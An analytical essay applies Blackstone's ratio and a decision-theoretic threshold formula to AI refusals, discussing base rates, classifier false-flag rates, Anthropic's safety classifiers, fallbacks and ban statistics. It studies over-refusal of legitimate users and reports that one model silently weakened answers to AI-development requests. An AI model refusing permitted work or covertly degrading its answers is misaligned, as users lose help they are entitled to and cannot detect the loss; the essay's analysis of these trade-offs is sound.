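# How many legitimate users should be refused to stop one malicious one

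## Blackstone's ratio and the question it raises for AI refusals

AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants refuse some requests because the answers could help someone do serious harm. They end up refusing some people who mean no harm and helping some who do. Criminal courts make similar mistakes when they convict innocent people and acquit guilty ones, and lawyers have argued for centuries over how many mistakes of one kind to accept to avoid one of the other. The best-known answer comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. AI companies face a similar problem whenever a request could come from either a legitimate user or a malicious one.

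### One request, two senders

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer might type this to patch a program before criminals find the hole, but a criminal who has obtained somebody else's program might type the same words and claim the program is his own. The developer is a legitimate user, meaning someone whose request serves no harmful purpose, whatever it looks like. The criminal is a malicious user, meaning someone who intends to use the answer to cause serious harm.

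If a developer and an attacker send the same words, and the system knows nothing else about them, it cannot systematically treat them differently. Models choose their words with some randomness, so one sender may be refused and the other helped, but both have the same chance of refusal. The company can therefore have a system that helps both or one that refuses both. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 of every 100 people who send these words are developers and one is an attacker. Refusing all of them turns away 99 legitimate users to stop one malicious user, a refused-to-stopped ratio of 99, while answering all of them helps the attacker.

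Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question is dual use, meaning that the answer can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Users can explain who they are and why they are asking, but a malicious user can make up the same explanation, and the system usually can't check it. Someone who wants to modify a virus so that it escapes the immune system can also split the project into a series of mundane questions, which might include the one about surface proteins. Wybitul argues that a system doesn't stop this person if it refuses the alarming request but answers the mundane ones.

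Many requests are easy to judge. A system should refuse to help steal someone's passwords, for example. Requests are harder to judge when the same wording could come from a legitimate or a malicious user. A system can then err by refusing a legitimate user or by helping a malicious one.

| | The system answers | The system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate user** | Correct answer. *In court: an innocent person goes free.* | Wrongful refusal, a false positive. *In court: an innocent person is convicted.* |
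| **Malicious user** | Wrongful compliance, a false negative. *In court: a guilty person goes free.* | Correct refusal. *In court: a guilty person is convicted.* |

A company can easily count its refusals, but filling in this table is much harder because the company seldom learns which row a user belonged in.

### How a system refuses

In the simplest case, the model itself refuses. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, and other developers do something similar. The model judges from the wording of the request and the conversation so far, so its judgement is limited by what the user has chosen to reveal.

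Many companies add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic used classifiers with Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, and either a weaker model answered them or the user got a refusal.

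A fallback hands the request to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and wrongful interventions, so it does not show how many legitimate users were affected. Classifiers also run on every request to the later Fable models, up to 5.2. Anthropic allows a fallback for most blocked requests but refuses others outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

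A fallback fits the table only roughly. Legitimate and malicious users both get a response, but from a model that knows less. Sending a legitimate user to that model is still an error, but a milder one than a flat refusal, and the user can see that it happened. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 originally also weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development in a way users could not see, and that researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. A legitimate user who received a weakened answer could not know that anything had gone wrong, and so could not complain.

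Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but that the company sets its classifier to block anyway, so that fewer harmful ones slip past. With a wide margin, the company accepts many wrongful refusals in advance. Unlike glitches, these refusals follow from a deliberate choice, rather like a court's decision about how much proof to demand.

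### Ten, or some other number

*n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997) collects the numbers that people have used in place of Blackstone's ten. Volokh uses *n* for the number of guilty people it is better to let go than to punish one innocent person. The article is partly a joke, and one section advises criminals which American states to move to, but it has more than two hundred footnotes and gives references for its quotations.

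Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish legal theorist, set *n* at 1,000 for executions. John Fortescue, an English chief justice, wrote in 1471 that he would rather twenty evildoers escaped death than that one man were unjustly condemned. In the seventeenth century the judge Matthew Hale chose five, also for executions. Blackstone doubled Hale's figure to ten and applied it to suffering in general, and Benjamin Franklin raised it to a hundred in a letter of 1785. According to Volokh, the courts of Florida and Oregon had endorsed a figure of one, those of New Mexico ninety-nine and those of Oklahoma a hundred, while twenty-one states had never ruled on the matter. A former British police superintendent told the BBC that his figure was 5,000.

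Hardly any of these people said why their number was the right one. Maimonides argued that once courts execute on anything less than certainty, the standard of proof will slip, case by case, until judges convict as they please. But as Volokh remarks, this argument for certainty supports an infinite *n* just as well as 1,000. Hale admitted that many undoubted witches escaped under his rule because good evidence of witchcraft was hard to come by, but he seems not to have asked whether five was the right number. In 1876 an American law review suggested that Blackstone, who apparently wrote with a bottle of wine beside him, had seen Hale's five double and written ten.

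The United States Supreme Court did not justify a particular ratio either. In 1895 it cited Fortescue, Hale and Blackstone in support of the presumption of innocence but declined to choose among their ratios. In 1978 Justice Blackmun called ten "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption". The economist Steven Landsburg (2010), on his blog *The Big Questions*, concluded from Volokh's survey that ten was simply the first number Blackstone thought of.

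It is easier to find moral reasons for putting the innocent first than for setting the ratio at ten to one. History also explains some of the maxim's appeal. Epps (2015) points out in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* that death was the only penalty for many crimes in Blackstone's time and earlier, but argues that this history gives no compelling reason to keep the principle today.

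An AI company that set its classifier to a ratio of ten because Blackstone said ten would be borrowing a figure that nobody had worked out. It could still borrow the idea that the two errors may differ in gravity, and that somebody has to say by how much. Judges have not applied the same ratio to every kind of legal decision. In 1979 the Supreme Court rejected the comparison between criminal trials and decisions to confine people to mental institutions, partly because a person with a serious untreated illness is not really free if the state leaves them alone. A federal judge in a 1992 case, whom Volokh also cites, thought that ten might be too high for such confinement and that three or five might be nearer. A chatbot's refusal resembles a criminal conviction even less than this kind of confinement does.

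### Bentham's auction

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought writers had taken the ratio too far. In a passage that Volokh reprints, he compared them to bidders at an auction for public applause. One would rather save several guilty men than condemn an innocent one, the next said ten, then a hundred, then a thousand. The winners were the writers who would convict nobody without mathematical certainty. Bentham said that no court ever has such certainty, so their rule means that "nobody ought to be punished, lest an innocent man be punished."

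The objection is a good one, and it applies in both directions. An AI company that tolerated no wrongful refusals could never refuse anything in the grey area, while one that tolerated no wrongful compliance would have to refuse everything there and probably a good deal outside it. Anthropic moved toward the second policy when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The ratio has to be some finite number between these extremes. A federal judge in Illinois complained in 1959 that any finite number puts a price on an innocent man. That is true, but courts that convict anyone at all already accept the risk of convicting innocent people.

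Bentham also replied that the maxim "supposes a dilemma which does not exist". He thought a court with good enough procedure could protect the innocent completely without letting the guilty off. For AI he was partly right. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from and retrained it. In the company's tests, fallbacks to the weaker model on biology requests dropped by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. Many of the earlier wrongful refusals had therefore added very little safety. But the improvement came from harmless requests that a better classifier could recognise, such as questions about lab results or symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, because a drug developer and a poisoner may want the same information. The dilemma remains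 for those requests because a classifier that sees only the text cannot gather more evidence, as a court can by calling another witness.

### The maxim in reverse

Some people have reversed Blackstone's maxim. Volokh reports, as hearsay, that the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck thought it better for ten innocent men to suffer than for one guilty man to escape. The attribution is weak because the source cited is a 1979 article on comparative fault. Feliks Dzerzhinsky, who founded the Soviet secret police, had a version that referred to executions. Most people would not want to be associated with either man, but that alone is not enough reason to dismiss the reversal as tyrannical.

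Landsburg shows why that conclusion is too hasty. Suppose that each execution of a murderer prevents ten further murders, as he says most studies of the subject had found. Then letting one murderer go leads to as many innocent deaths as executing ten innocent men by mistake, which reverses Blackstone's ratio. The figures are very doubtful. Landsburg himself notes that studies of what happens when a place adopts the death penalty tend to find no deterrent effect, and one of his readers added that execution would deter less and less as the state executed more innocent people. Landsburg does not endorse the reversed ratio either, because he expects that police and prosecutors would use such a low standard of proof against people they disliked. Despite these objections, the argument still shows that the number of innocent people it is worth burdening depends on what the guilty one will do if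 nobody stops him.

Blackstone accepts that guilty people will go free so that one innocent person is spared. A company with strict AI safeguards reverses that priority by refusing legitimate users to stop one malicious user. Anthropic said it expected a high number of false positives in biology when it launched Fable 5, but went ahead because misuse there could be catastrophic. It did not say how many false positives it would have considered too many.

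The two ratios also compare different groups. Blackstone's ratio compares two kinds of error, guilty people acquitted and innocent people convicted. The refused-to-stopped ratio compares legitimate and malicious users among those refused, and it leaves out the malicious users who got through. A court that convicts ninety-nine guilty people and one innocent person, and acquits ten other guilty people, matches Blackstone's ten to one exactly, yet ninety-nine of the hundred people it convicted are guilty. The coding assistant in the invented example above had the reverse proportion, because it refused ninety-nine developers to stop one attacker.

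The two ways of counting coincide when a company decides whether to extend its safeguards to one more kind of request. The system would otherwise have helped each malicious user it newly stops, so the company would be accepting more wrongful refusals in exchange for fewer wrongful compliances. It can calculate a cut-off for refusing only after deciding how many wrongful refusals it would accept to prevent one wrongful compliance.

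An American court has faced a trade of this shape. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), which appears in one of Volokh's footnotes, the Supreme Court of California borrowed a thought experiment about locking people up before they do anything. One person in a thousand will kill, and a test sorts killers from harmless people with 95% accuracy. Give it to 100,000 people and it picks out 95 of the 100 killers, along with 4,995 people who would never have hurt anyone. If it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to suffer, the court asked, how can it be better to confine fifty-four harmless people "lest one dangerous man be free"? (The division gives nearer fifty-three.)

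The court thought the answer was obvious, and for confinement it probably is. But a developer whom a coding assistant refuses loses some time and perhaps some work, which is much less serious than losing their liberty, and a malicious user with a biological weapon could kill many more people than the court's one killer. Both differences would allow a higher number than the court would tolerate. However, confinement does stop the killer, while a malicious user whom one AI system refuses can try another.

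## How a ratio of errors becomes a threshold for refusing

The California court's figure of fifty-three harmless people confined for each killer confined is a refused-to-stopped ratio, with confinement in place of refusal. The same test also has an error ratio, which compares the number of harmless people confined with the number of killers missed.

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, 100 of them malicious, and refuses everyone the test flags. It turns away 4,995 legitimate users and helps the five malicious ones the test missed, so it makes 999 wrongful refusals for each wrongful compliance.

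Neither figure measures how bad the mistakes are, so somebody has to decide how many wrongful refusals would be as bad as one wrongful compliance. That number is the cost ratio, and it can't be worked out by counting users.

### What Blackstone meant by ten

Blackstone's sentence could mean that courts should free about ten guilty people for each innocent person they convict, or that convicting one innocent person is as bad as freeing ten guilty ones. The first is a ratio of how often the two errors occur, and the second is a ratio of how bad they are. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, find the wording ambiguous.

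Judges have used both readings, sometimes together. In *In re Winship* (1970), US Supreme Court Justice Harlan wrote that the standard of proof affects how often each error occurs, and that the choice of standard should reflect how bad each error is. Some commentators thought he was demanding many more wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions. DeKay, in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996), thinks they misread him. Harlan claimed only that a lower standard of proof leads to fewer wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, which is true. DeKay also points out that Justice Blackmun's 1978 remark about ten concerned a cost ratio, whereas Justice Douglas, writing outside the Court in 1957, was counting people.

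Other lawyers think the number was never meant for calculation. Quantitative Jurisprudence's *Blackstone's Ratio in contemporary jurisprudence*, an annotated bibliography, quotes two of them. Michael Risinger takes ten to mean only that convicting the innocent is much worse than acquitting the guilty. Keith Findley argues that the maxim rests on the view that it is far worse for a state to deliberately take away a citizen's liberty than for a private criminal to hurt someone and escape. If Findley is right, an AI company can't take its number from Blackstone, because a chatbot that declines to answer is not a state putting somebody in prison. The company still has to weigh refusing legitimate users against helping malicious ones.

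Researchers can try to measure an error ratio after decisions have been made, as Bushway tries to do for murder cases and hiring in *Estimating Empirical Blackstone Ratios in Two Settings*. Decision-makers need a cost ratio beforehand, because the refusal threshold depends on it.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the sender of a request is malicious, given all the information the system has about the request. Let *H* be the harm from wrongly complying and *C* the harm from wrongly refusing, measured in the same units.

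If the system answers, it does harm only when the user is malicious, so the expected cost of answering is *p* × *H*. If it refuses, it does harm only when the user is legitimate, so the expected cost of refusing is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The system should refuse when answering has the higher expected cost:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *pH* > *C* − *pC*. Moving the *p* terms together gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, and so the system should refuse when

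*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold. It depends only on the ratio of *H* to *C*, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow makes the same point about high stakes in criminal trials.

| Harm of one wrongful compliance, counted in wrongful refusals (*H*/*C*) | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|
| one tenth | 91% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
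| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

In the invented example, 99 developers ask the system to "find vulnerabilities in my code" for every attacker who does, so *p* is 1%. If helping the attacker is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a developer, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the system should refuse everyone who sends the request. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2%, and the system should answer.

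The law professor John Kaplan published the legal version of this rule in 1968, in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*. According to Koppl's restatement in *Comment on Laudan* (2018), a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt times the "disutility of acquitting a guilty man" exceeds the probability of innocence times the disutility of convicting an innocent one. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare write the same inequality in symbols and solve it for the probability, with the same result as above.

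In a criminal trial, a wrongful conviction corresponds to a wrongful refusal. If it is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then *C* is 10, *H* is 1, and the jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* uses a ratio of nine to one, which gives exactly 90%. When the two errors are equally bad, as they arguably are in a dispute over money, the threshold is 50%, roughly the standard in civil courts.

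The 50% threshold also produces the fewest expected mistakes, whatever the mix of cases. A company that sets its threshold at 0.1% accepts many more mistakes. When it refuses the 99 developers and the attacker, it makes 99 mistakes to avoid one, because it thinks answering the attacker would have been worse than refusing all the developers.

### What the formula leaves out

Kaplan's rule counts the harm of each error but gives no value to correct decisions. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, gives a fuller formula with a value for all four outcomes, and lists critics since 1971 who have objected to the shorter one. DeKay makes the related objection that the usual scale for the value of an outcome, like the Celsius scale, has no natural zero. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, and calling one outcome ten times as bad as another likewise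 means little until somebody says what each is being compared with.

Differences between outcomes have meaningful ratios, which solves the problem for refusals. *C* should be the difference between answering a legitimate user and refusing them, and *H* the difference between helping a malicious user and refusing them. With those definitions, the short formula is exact and already accounts for correct decisions. *H* can therefore be small even when the user's plan is terrible, if they can get the same answer elsewhere in a minute.

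Pi and colleagues defend the short formula in a similar way. They argue that the cost of a false conviction is the lost benefit of a correct acquittal, so including both would count the same thing twice. Günther instead defends the formula by arguing that a correct conviction and a correct acquittal both do perfect justice, so neither has any cost.

Günther argues that a judge should never convict a person who is more likely innocent than guilty. He reasons that every wrong verdict is unjust, but a wrongful conviction also inflicts an undeserved punishment, so it is always worse than a wrongful acquittal and the threshold can't fall below 50%. He gets this result by deliberately excluding benefits such as deterring crime or locking up dangerous people. An AI company can't exclude the corresponding benefit, since preventing harm is the main reason to refuse at all. Once it counts that benefit,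 the threshold can fall low enough that the company would refuse someone who is 99% likely to be legitimate.

### The last user refused and the average one

The threshold shows how many legitimate users a system should refuse to stop one malicious one, but only for requests right at the cut-off. If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, requests at the threshold come from 1,000 legitimate users for every malicious one. Refusing them causes 1,000 wrongful refusals and prevents one wrongful compliance, so the company neither gains nor loses overall. *H*/*C* is therefore the largest number of legitimate users worth refusing per malicious user among the least suspicious requests that the system still refuses.

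The average over all refusals will normally be lower, because the system also refuses requests that are much more suspicious. Suppose a system receives four kinds of request, each with 100 malicious users among its senders, and the company has set *H* at 1,000 times *C*.

| Chance that the sender is malicious | Legitimate users | Malicious users | Legitimate users per malicious user | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
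| 1 in 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | Refuse |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 100 | 99 | Refuse |
| 1 in 800 | 79,900 | 100 | 799 | Refuse |
| 1 in 2,000 | 199,900 | 100 | 1,999 | Answer |

The system refuses 89,900 legitimate users and 300 malicious ones, or about 300 legitimate users for each malicious one it stops. It was nevertheless right to refuse a group in which that ratio was 799 to 1.

A company could easily refuse too many people if it looked only at the average. Suppose it accepts up to 1,000 wrongful refusals to prevent one wrongful compliance, and its current ratio is 300. Refusing the last group as well would raise the average to only about 725, well within the limit. But those extra refusals would turn away 199,900 legitimate users to stop 100 malicious ones, or about 2,000 for each malicious user, which is twice the company's limit.

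A critic can make the same mistake in the other direction, by concluding that a system's threshold is too strict because it refuses 300 legitimate users for every malicious one. To judge the threshold, the critic would need to know that ratio among the system's most doubtful refusals, and how harmful the company considers each kind of error.

### Why a 91% threshold does not give ten to one

The calculation does not work in reverse, so a court with a 91% threshold will not necessarily free ten guilty people for each innocent one it convicts. Judge Weinstein made this inference in *United States v. Fatico* (1978). He wrote that a standard of 95% or 99% would mean preferring to free twenty or a hundred guilty people, respectively, rather than convict more than one innocent person, and he put Blackstone's standard at a little over 90%.

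DeKay proved that an error ratio can't be inferred from a threshold alone, because the ratio also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the innocent. With the right mix of defendants, a 91% threshold can produce any error ratio, including one with more innocent people convicted than guilty people freed. Hamer, in *Probabilistic standards of proof, their complements and the errors*, likewise holds that any such calculation requires an assumption about how certain the evidence is across all cases.

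Two invented towns show how this happens. Each tries 1,000 defendants, uses the 91% threshold, and has juries whose probabilities are exactly right.

In Ashby, 500 defendants each have a 92% chance of being guilty, and the other 500 each have a 2% chance. The juries convict everyone in the first group, and 40 of them (8%) are innocent. They acquit everyone in the second group, and 10 of them (2%) are guilty. The juries therefore convict four innocent people for each guilty person they acquit.

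In Barton, 500 defendants each have a 99% chance of being guilty, and another 500 each have an 80% chance. The juries convict the first group, which includes five innocent people, and acquit the second, which includes 400 guilty people. They therefore free 80 guilty people for each innocent person they convict.

Both towns followed the rule, but neither came close to a ratio of ten to one. To reach it, Ashby would have to convict about 273 of the people in its 92% group and release the other 227, although the evidence against them was just as strong. Barton would have to convict 125 people from its 80% group. The table shows the harm this would do, counting each guilty person freed as 1 and each innocent person convicted as 10.

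| | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people freed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby, 91% threshold | 40 | 10 | 410 |
| Ashby, made to reach ten to one | about 22 | about 219 | about 440 |
| Barton, 91% threshold | 5 | 400 | 450 |
| Barton, made to reach ten to one | 30 | 300 | 600 |

Each town does worse by aiming at the error ratio, even if we agree with Blackstone that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Barton would convict 25 more innocent people to punish 100 more guilty ones, but at ten to one, those 25 convictions are as bad as 250 wrongful acquittals. This supports DeKay's conclusion that the fault lies with "the desire to achieve a certain error ratio" and not with probability thresholds. Laudan (2008), in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, also calls it ill-conceived to set the standard of proof by the ratio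 of errors.

The same thing happens with refusals. Suppose the 80,000 users in the one-in-800 group stop using the chatbot described earlier. The threshold stays at 0.1%, and the system treats every remaining user as before. Yet its refused-to-stopped ratio falls from about 300 to 50, and its error ratio falls from 899 wrongful refusals per wrongful compliance to 100. A company that had promised to keep either ratio fixed would have to treat the remaining users differently, although nothing about them had changed.

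A threshold does put a ceiling on the ratio of innocent to guilty people among those convicted. If a court convicts only above 91%, and its probabilities are right, it should expect to convict at least ten guilty people for every innocent one. Ashby convicted 11.5 guilty people for every innocent one (460 and 40), and Barton convicted 99 (495 and five). Similarly, a system that refuses only above 0.1% should expect to refuse at most about 1,000 legitimate users per malicious user, averaged over all its refusals. The actual figure could be anywhere below that.

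### Do Pi, Parisi and Luppi answer DeKay?

Pi and colleagues want courts to give jurors a numerical threshold based on the ratios that judges have already endorsed. DeKay's proof rules this out if those are error ratios, so Pi and colleagues propose reading them as cost ratios. On this reading, when a judge says that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, the judge is estimating that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The formula then gives a threshold of 91%.

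It is better to use a ratio as a claim about how much harm each kind of error does than as a bare target for errors. As Pi and colleagues say, a bare target gives people nothing to argue about beyond the fact that Blackstone wanted ten. With a claim about harm, people can look for evidence of what a wrongful conviction does to a person and their family, or what a wrongly acquitted robber goes on to do. An AI company can do the same for a developer who loses an afternoon and an attacker who gains a working exploit.

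But this reading doesn't refute DeKay, who had already shown that no threshold can guarantee an error ratio and had faulted the aim of guaranteeing one. Pi and colleagues in effect give up that aim but don't quite notice, since they go on to write that the outcomes "will be identical" whether a court aims at a distribution of errors or at the lowest cost. Ashby and Barton show that the outcomes will differ.

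They also wrongly attribute the gap between thresholds and error ratios to jurors misjudging probabilities. They discuss an example by the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, in which a 70% threshold leads to three wrongful convictions and forty-four wrongful acquittals. (They give forty-six, but the rows of the example add up to forty-four.) They fairly object that the jurors in this example are badly mistaken, since the defendants the jurors think 5% likely to be guilty include four guilty people and three innocent ones. But the juries in Ashby and Barton were never mistaken about a probability, and there was still a gap between their thresholds and their error ratios.

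Pi and colleagues mix up two of the ratios in their answer to Lillquist. They imagine a prosecutor who charges 100 people, 91 guilty and nine innocent. All the guilty people plead guilty, and juries convict all the innocent ones. Pi and colleagues say that this result "satisfies the desired 10:1 ratio", but the example has nine wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals. Their ratio of about ten to one is between guilty and innocent people punished, which corresponds to the ratio of malicious users stopped to legitimate users refused.

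Pi and colleagues report three objections DeKay made to reading the ratios as costs. He doubted that the people who quoted the ratios meant them that way, he objected to leaving out the value of correct verdicts, and he pointed out that jurors would still have to estimate the probability of guilt. Pi and colleagues reply to the first objection that the wording is open enough to allow this reading, which seems right. The argument about counting the same thing twice answers the second. They admit that the third is serious, and they have no real solution beyond the hope that a rule designed to reduce costs will tend to reduce them even when jurors' estimates are somewhat off.

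Another weakness of their proposal is the quality of its numbers. If a judge's ratio estimates the relative harm of the two errors, the judge should know something about those harms. Pi and colleagues concede that judges seldom find out who was guilty, and that a judge may have repeated a figure from law school or picked a number that seemed large. Their list of American states shows how little we can rely on the ratios. Massachusetts courts have followed Harlan, who said that convicting the innocent is far worse than acquitting the guilty but gave no figure. Pi and colleagues enter this as a ratio of at least one, which makes the threshold for a criminal conviction 50%, the same as in an ordinary civil lawsuit. Idaho, where a court said "many", gets a threshold of 98%.

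An AI company that wants a defensible threshold is thus like a court that has accepted Kaplan's formula but rejected Blackstone's number, and it has to estimate *H* and *C* itself. If its estimate of *H*/*C* is ten times too high, it will refuse, at the margin, up to ten times as many legitimate users per malicious one as it should.

### Getting the probability right

DeKay's objection about probabilities applies to AI systems too. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the company picks the score above which the system refuses. A score of 0.2% is useful only if about two in every thousand requests with that score really come from malicious users. If the true figure is two in ten thousand, a system with a 0.1% threshold will wrongly refuse those requests, turning away 4,999 legitimate users for each malicious one while the company believes the number is 499. Checking the scores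 is difficult because the company seldom learns which users were malicious, just as judges seldom learn which defendants were guilty.

Classifiers have one advantage over juries because their operators can set the cut-off as a number. Courts have mostly refused to give jurors one, and an experiment that Pi and colleagues describe suggests that this matters. The psychologists Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave mock jurors the same case under the three American standards of proof. When the instructions used only words, 31% of jurors found against the defendant under the weakest standard, 38% under the middle one and 43% under the strictest. These differences were not statistically significant, and they were in the opposite order to the one the law intends. When the instructions used only numbers, the figures were 66%, 52% and 31%, which is the intended order. A chatbot that decides whether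 to refuse from written guidance about "likely" misuse may be closer to the jurors who received only words.

The company can also take its time choosing a threshold. When it sets a classifier's threshold before release, it is in the position of a lawmaker rather than a juror. Laurence Tribe, the best-known critic of mathematics in the courtroom, argued in *Trial by Mathematics* that jurors should not use it, but he allowed that a lawmaker might use a model like Kaplan's to set standards for the whole system. The Supreme Court similarly said in 1982 that a standard of proof has to be fixed in advance for the general run of cases.

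Koppl raises a problem that gets worse as the threshold gets lower. He was responding to Laudan's proposal to convict repeat offenders on a standard of about 70%, because wrongly acquitting them does more harm. Suppose jurors learn of a defendant's record and think him 80% likely to be guilty before they hear any other evidence. They are already above the threshold, and Koppl was unhappy with a rule that would have them convict even if the other evidence pointed mildly towards innocence.

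A refusal threshold of 0.1% can have the same effect on people with no record. If one in a hundred users who ask about a subject is malicious, each user starts with a 1% chance of being malicious, ten times the threshold. The system should then answer only when the details of a request are at least ten times as likely to come from a legitimate user as from a malicious one, which puts the burden on users to appear legitimate. If only one in 100,000 is malicious, the burden is reversed, and the system should answer unless the details are at least a hundred times as likely to come from a malicious user as from a legitimate one.

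## How rare malicious users are, and how that changes the count

The base rate is the share of malicious users among everyone who sends a given kind of request. It is the starting probability in the threshold calculation, and it largely determines how many legitimate users a system refuses for each malicious one. Two companies with equally accurate classifiers can differ a thousandfold in this ratio because attackers are rarer at one of them.

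### A million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, each from a different person, and 100 of those people are malicious. The company's classifier catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 90 malicious users and refuses 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones, or about 111 legitimate users for each malicious user it stops.

This classifier correctly classifies 99% of the people it checks, but 99% of the people it refuses are legitimate users. Malicious users are so rare that 1% of legitimate users is many more people than 90% of malicious ones.

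If the company cuts false flags from 1% to 0.05%, it refuses only about 500 legitimate users, and the ratio falls to about 5.6 to one. If it instead improves the classifier to catch all 100 malicious users, the ratio falls only from 111 to 100. The second improvement can still be more valuable. If helping a malicious user is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one, catching the last ten is worth as much as avoiding 10,000 wrongful refusals, while cutting the false flags avoids about 9,500.

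The number of legitimate users refused for each malicious user stopped is the number of legitimate users per malicious user, multiplied by the false-flag rate and divided by the catch rate. The table shows the results for other base rates, all with a catch rate of 90%.

| Malicious users | Legitimate users refused per malicious user stopped, at 1% false flags | The same, at 0.05% false flags |
|---|---|---|
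| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 111 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,111 | 56 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 11,111 | 556 |

Engineers can measure and improve the false-flag rate, at least roughly. They have much less control over the base rate, and usually don't know which row of the table applies to their system.

### What Anthropic's classifiers refuse

Anthropic has published refusal rates for two generations of classifiers that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real customers' requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a refusal rate of 0.05% for the January 2026 version. In the newer system, a probe that takes little compute checks every exchange using the model's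 internal activity, and a stronger classifier examines the suspicious ones, reading the request and the answer together.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was the difference in refusal rate between Claude with and without classifiers in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, which was not a statistically significant increase. The 0.05% was the share of all queries that the new system flagged during a month of shadow deployment, in which a system runs on real traffic without its decisions taking effect. Cunningham and colleagues also report a production rate of 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design. Compared with that, the new system refuses about a third less. Two of their intermediate designs refused even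 less, under 0.04%, but they needed more compute, and hired attackers broke them more often per attempt.

Neither figure is a false-flag rate. Anthropic's announcement describes both as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines the 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, which includes any from malicious users.

Whether a given refusal rate does more good than harm depends on how many requests are malicious. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. Suppose the classifier catches every malicious request. If there is only one, the other 499 refusals are wrongful, and the ratio is 499 to one. If there are 100, 400 refusals are wrongful, and the ratio is 4 to one. If the company thinks one wrongful compliance is as bad as 100 wrongful refusals, its classifier does more harm than good in the first case and much more good than harm in the second, although some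 of its most doubtful refusals may still be mistakes.

The company could estimate the ratio directly, without knowing the base rate, by having people read a sample of the refused conversations. This would work only if the readers could recognise malice, and people also ask for forbidden things out of curiosity, for a novel, or to test the safeguards. When Anthropic put a demonstration of its first classifiers online in February 2025 and invited the public to break it, 339 serious participants tried to extract answers about chemical weapons in more than 300,000 chats. Anyone who read those chats without knowing about the contest would have mistaken many of the participants for malicious users, but they were legitimate, and Anthropic paid four of the entrants a total of $55,000.

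Finding the malicious users whom the system helped is even harder. In the example of a million requests, about 990,000 people received answers and ten of them were malicious, so a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 conversations to find one. A sample of 5,000, the size Anthropic used in 2025, would probably contain none.

Companies can choose a cut-off without this information. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted each classifier until it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how many attacks got past it. This is a fair way to compare classifiers because they all have the same refusal rate on those conversations. But it doesn't show whether 0.1% is a sensible rate, which depends on how many malicious users the refusals stop.

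### Banned accounts

The number of accounts a company bans may not show how many malicious users it has. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026. The earlier figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last column is calculated from the others.

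| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

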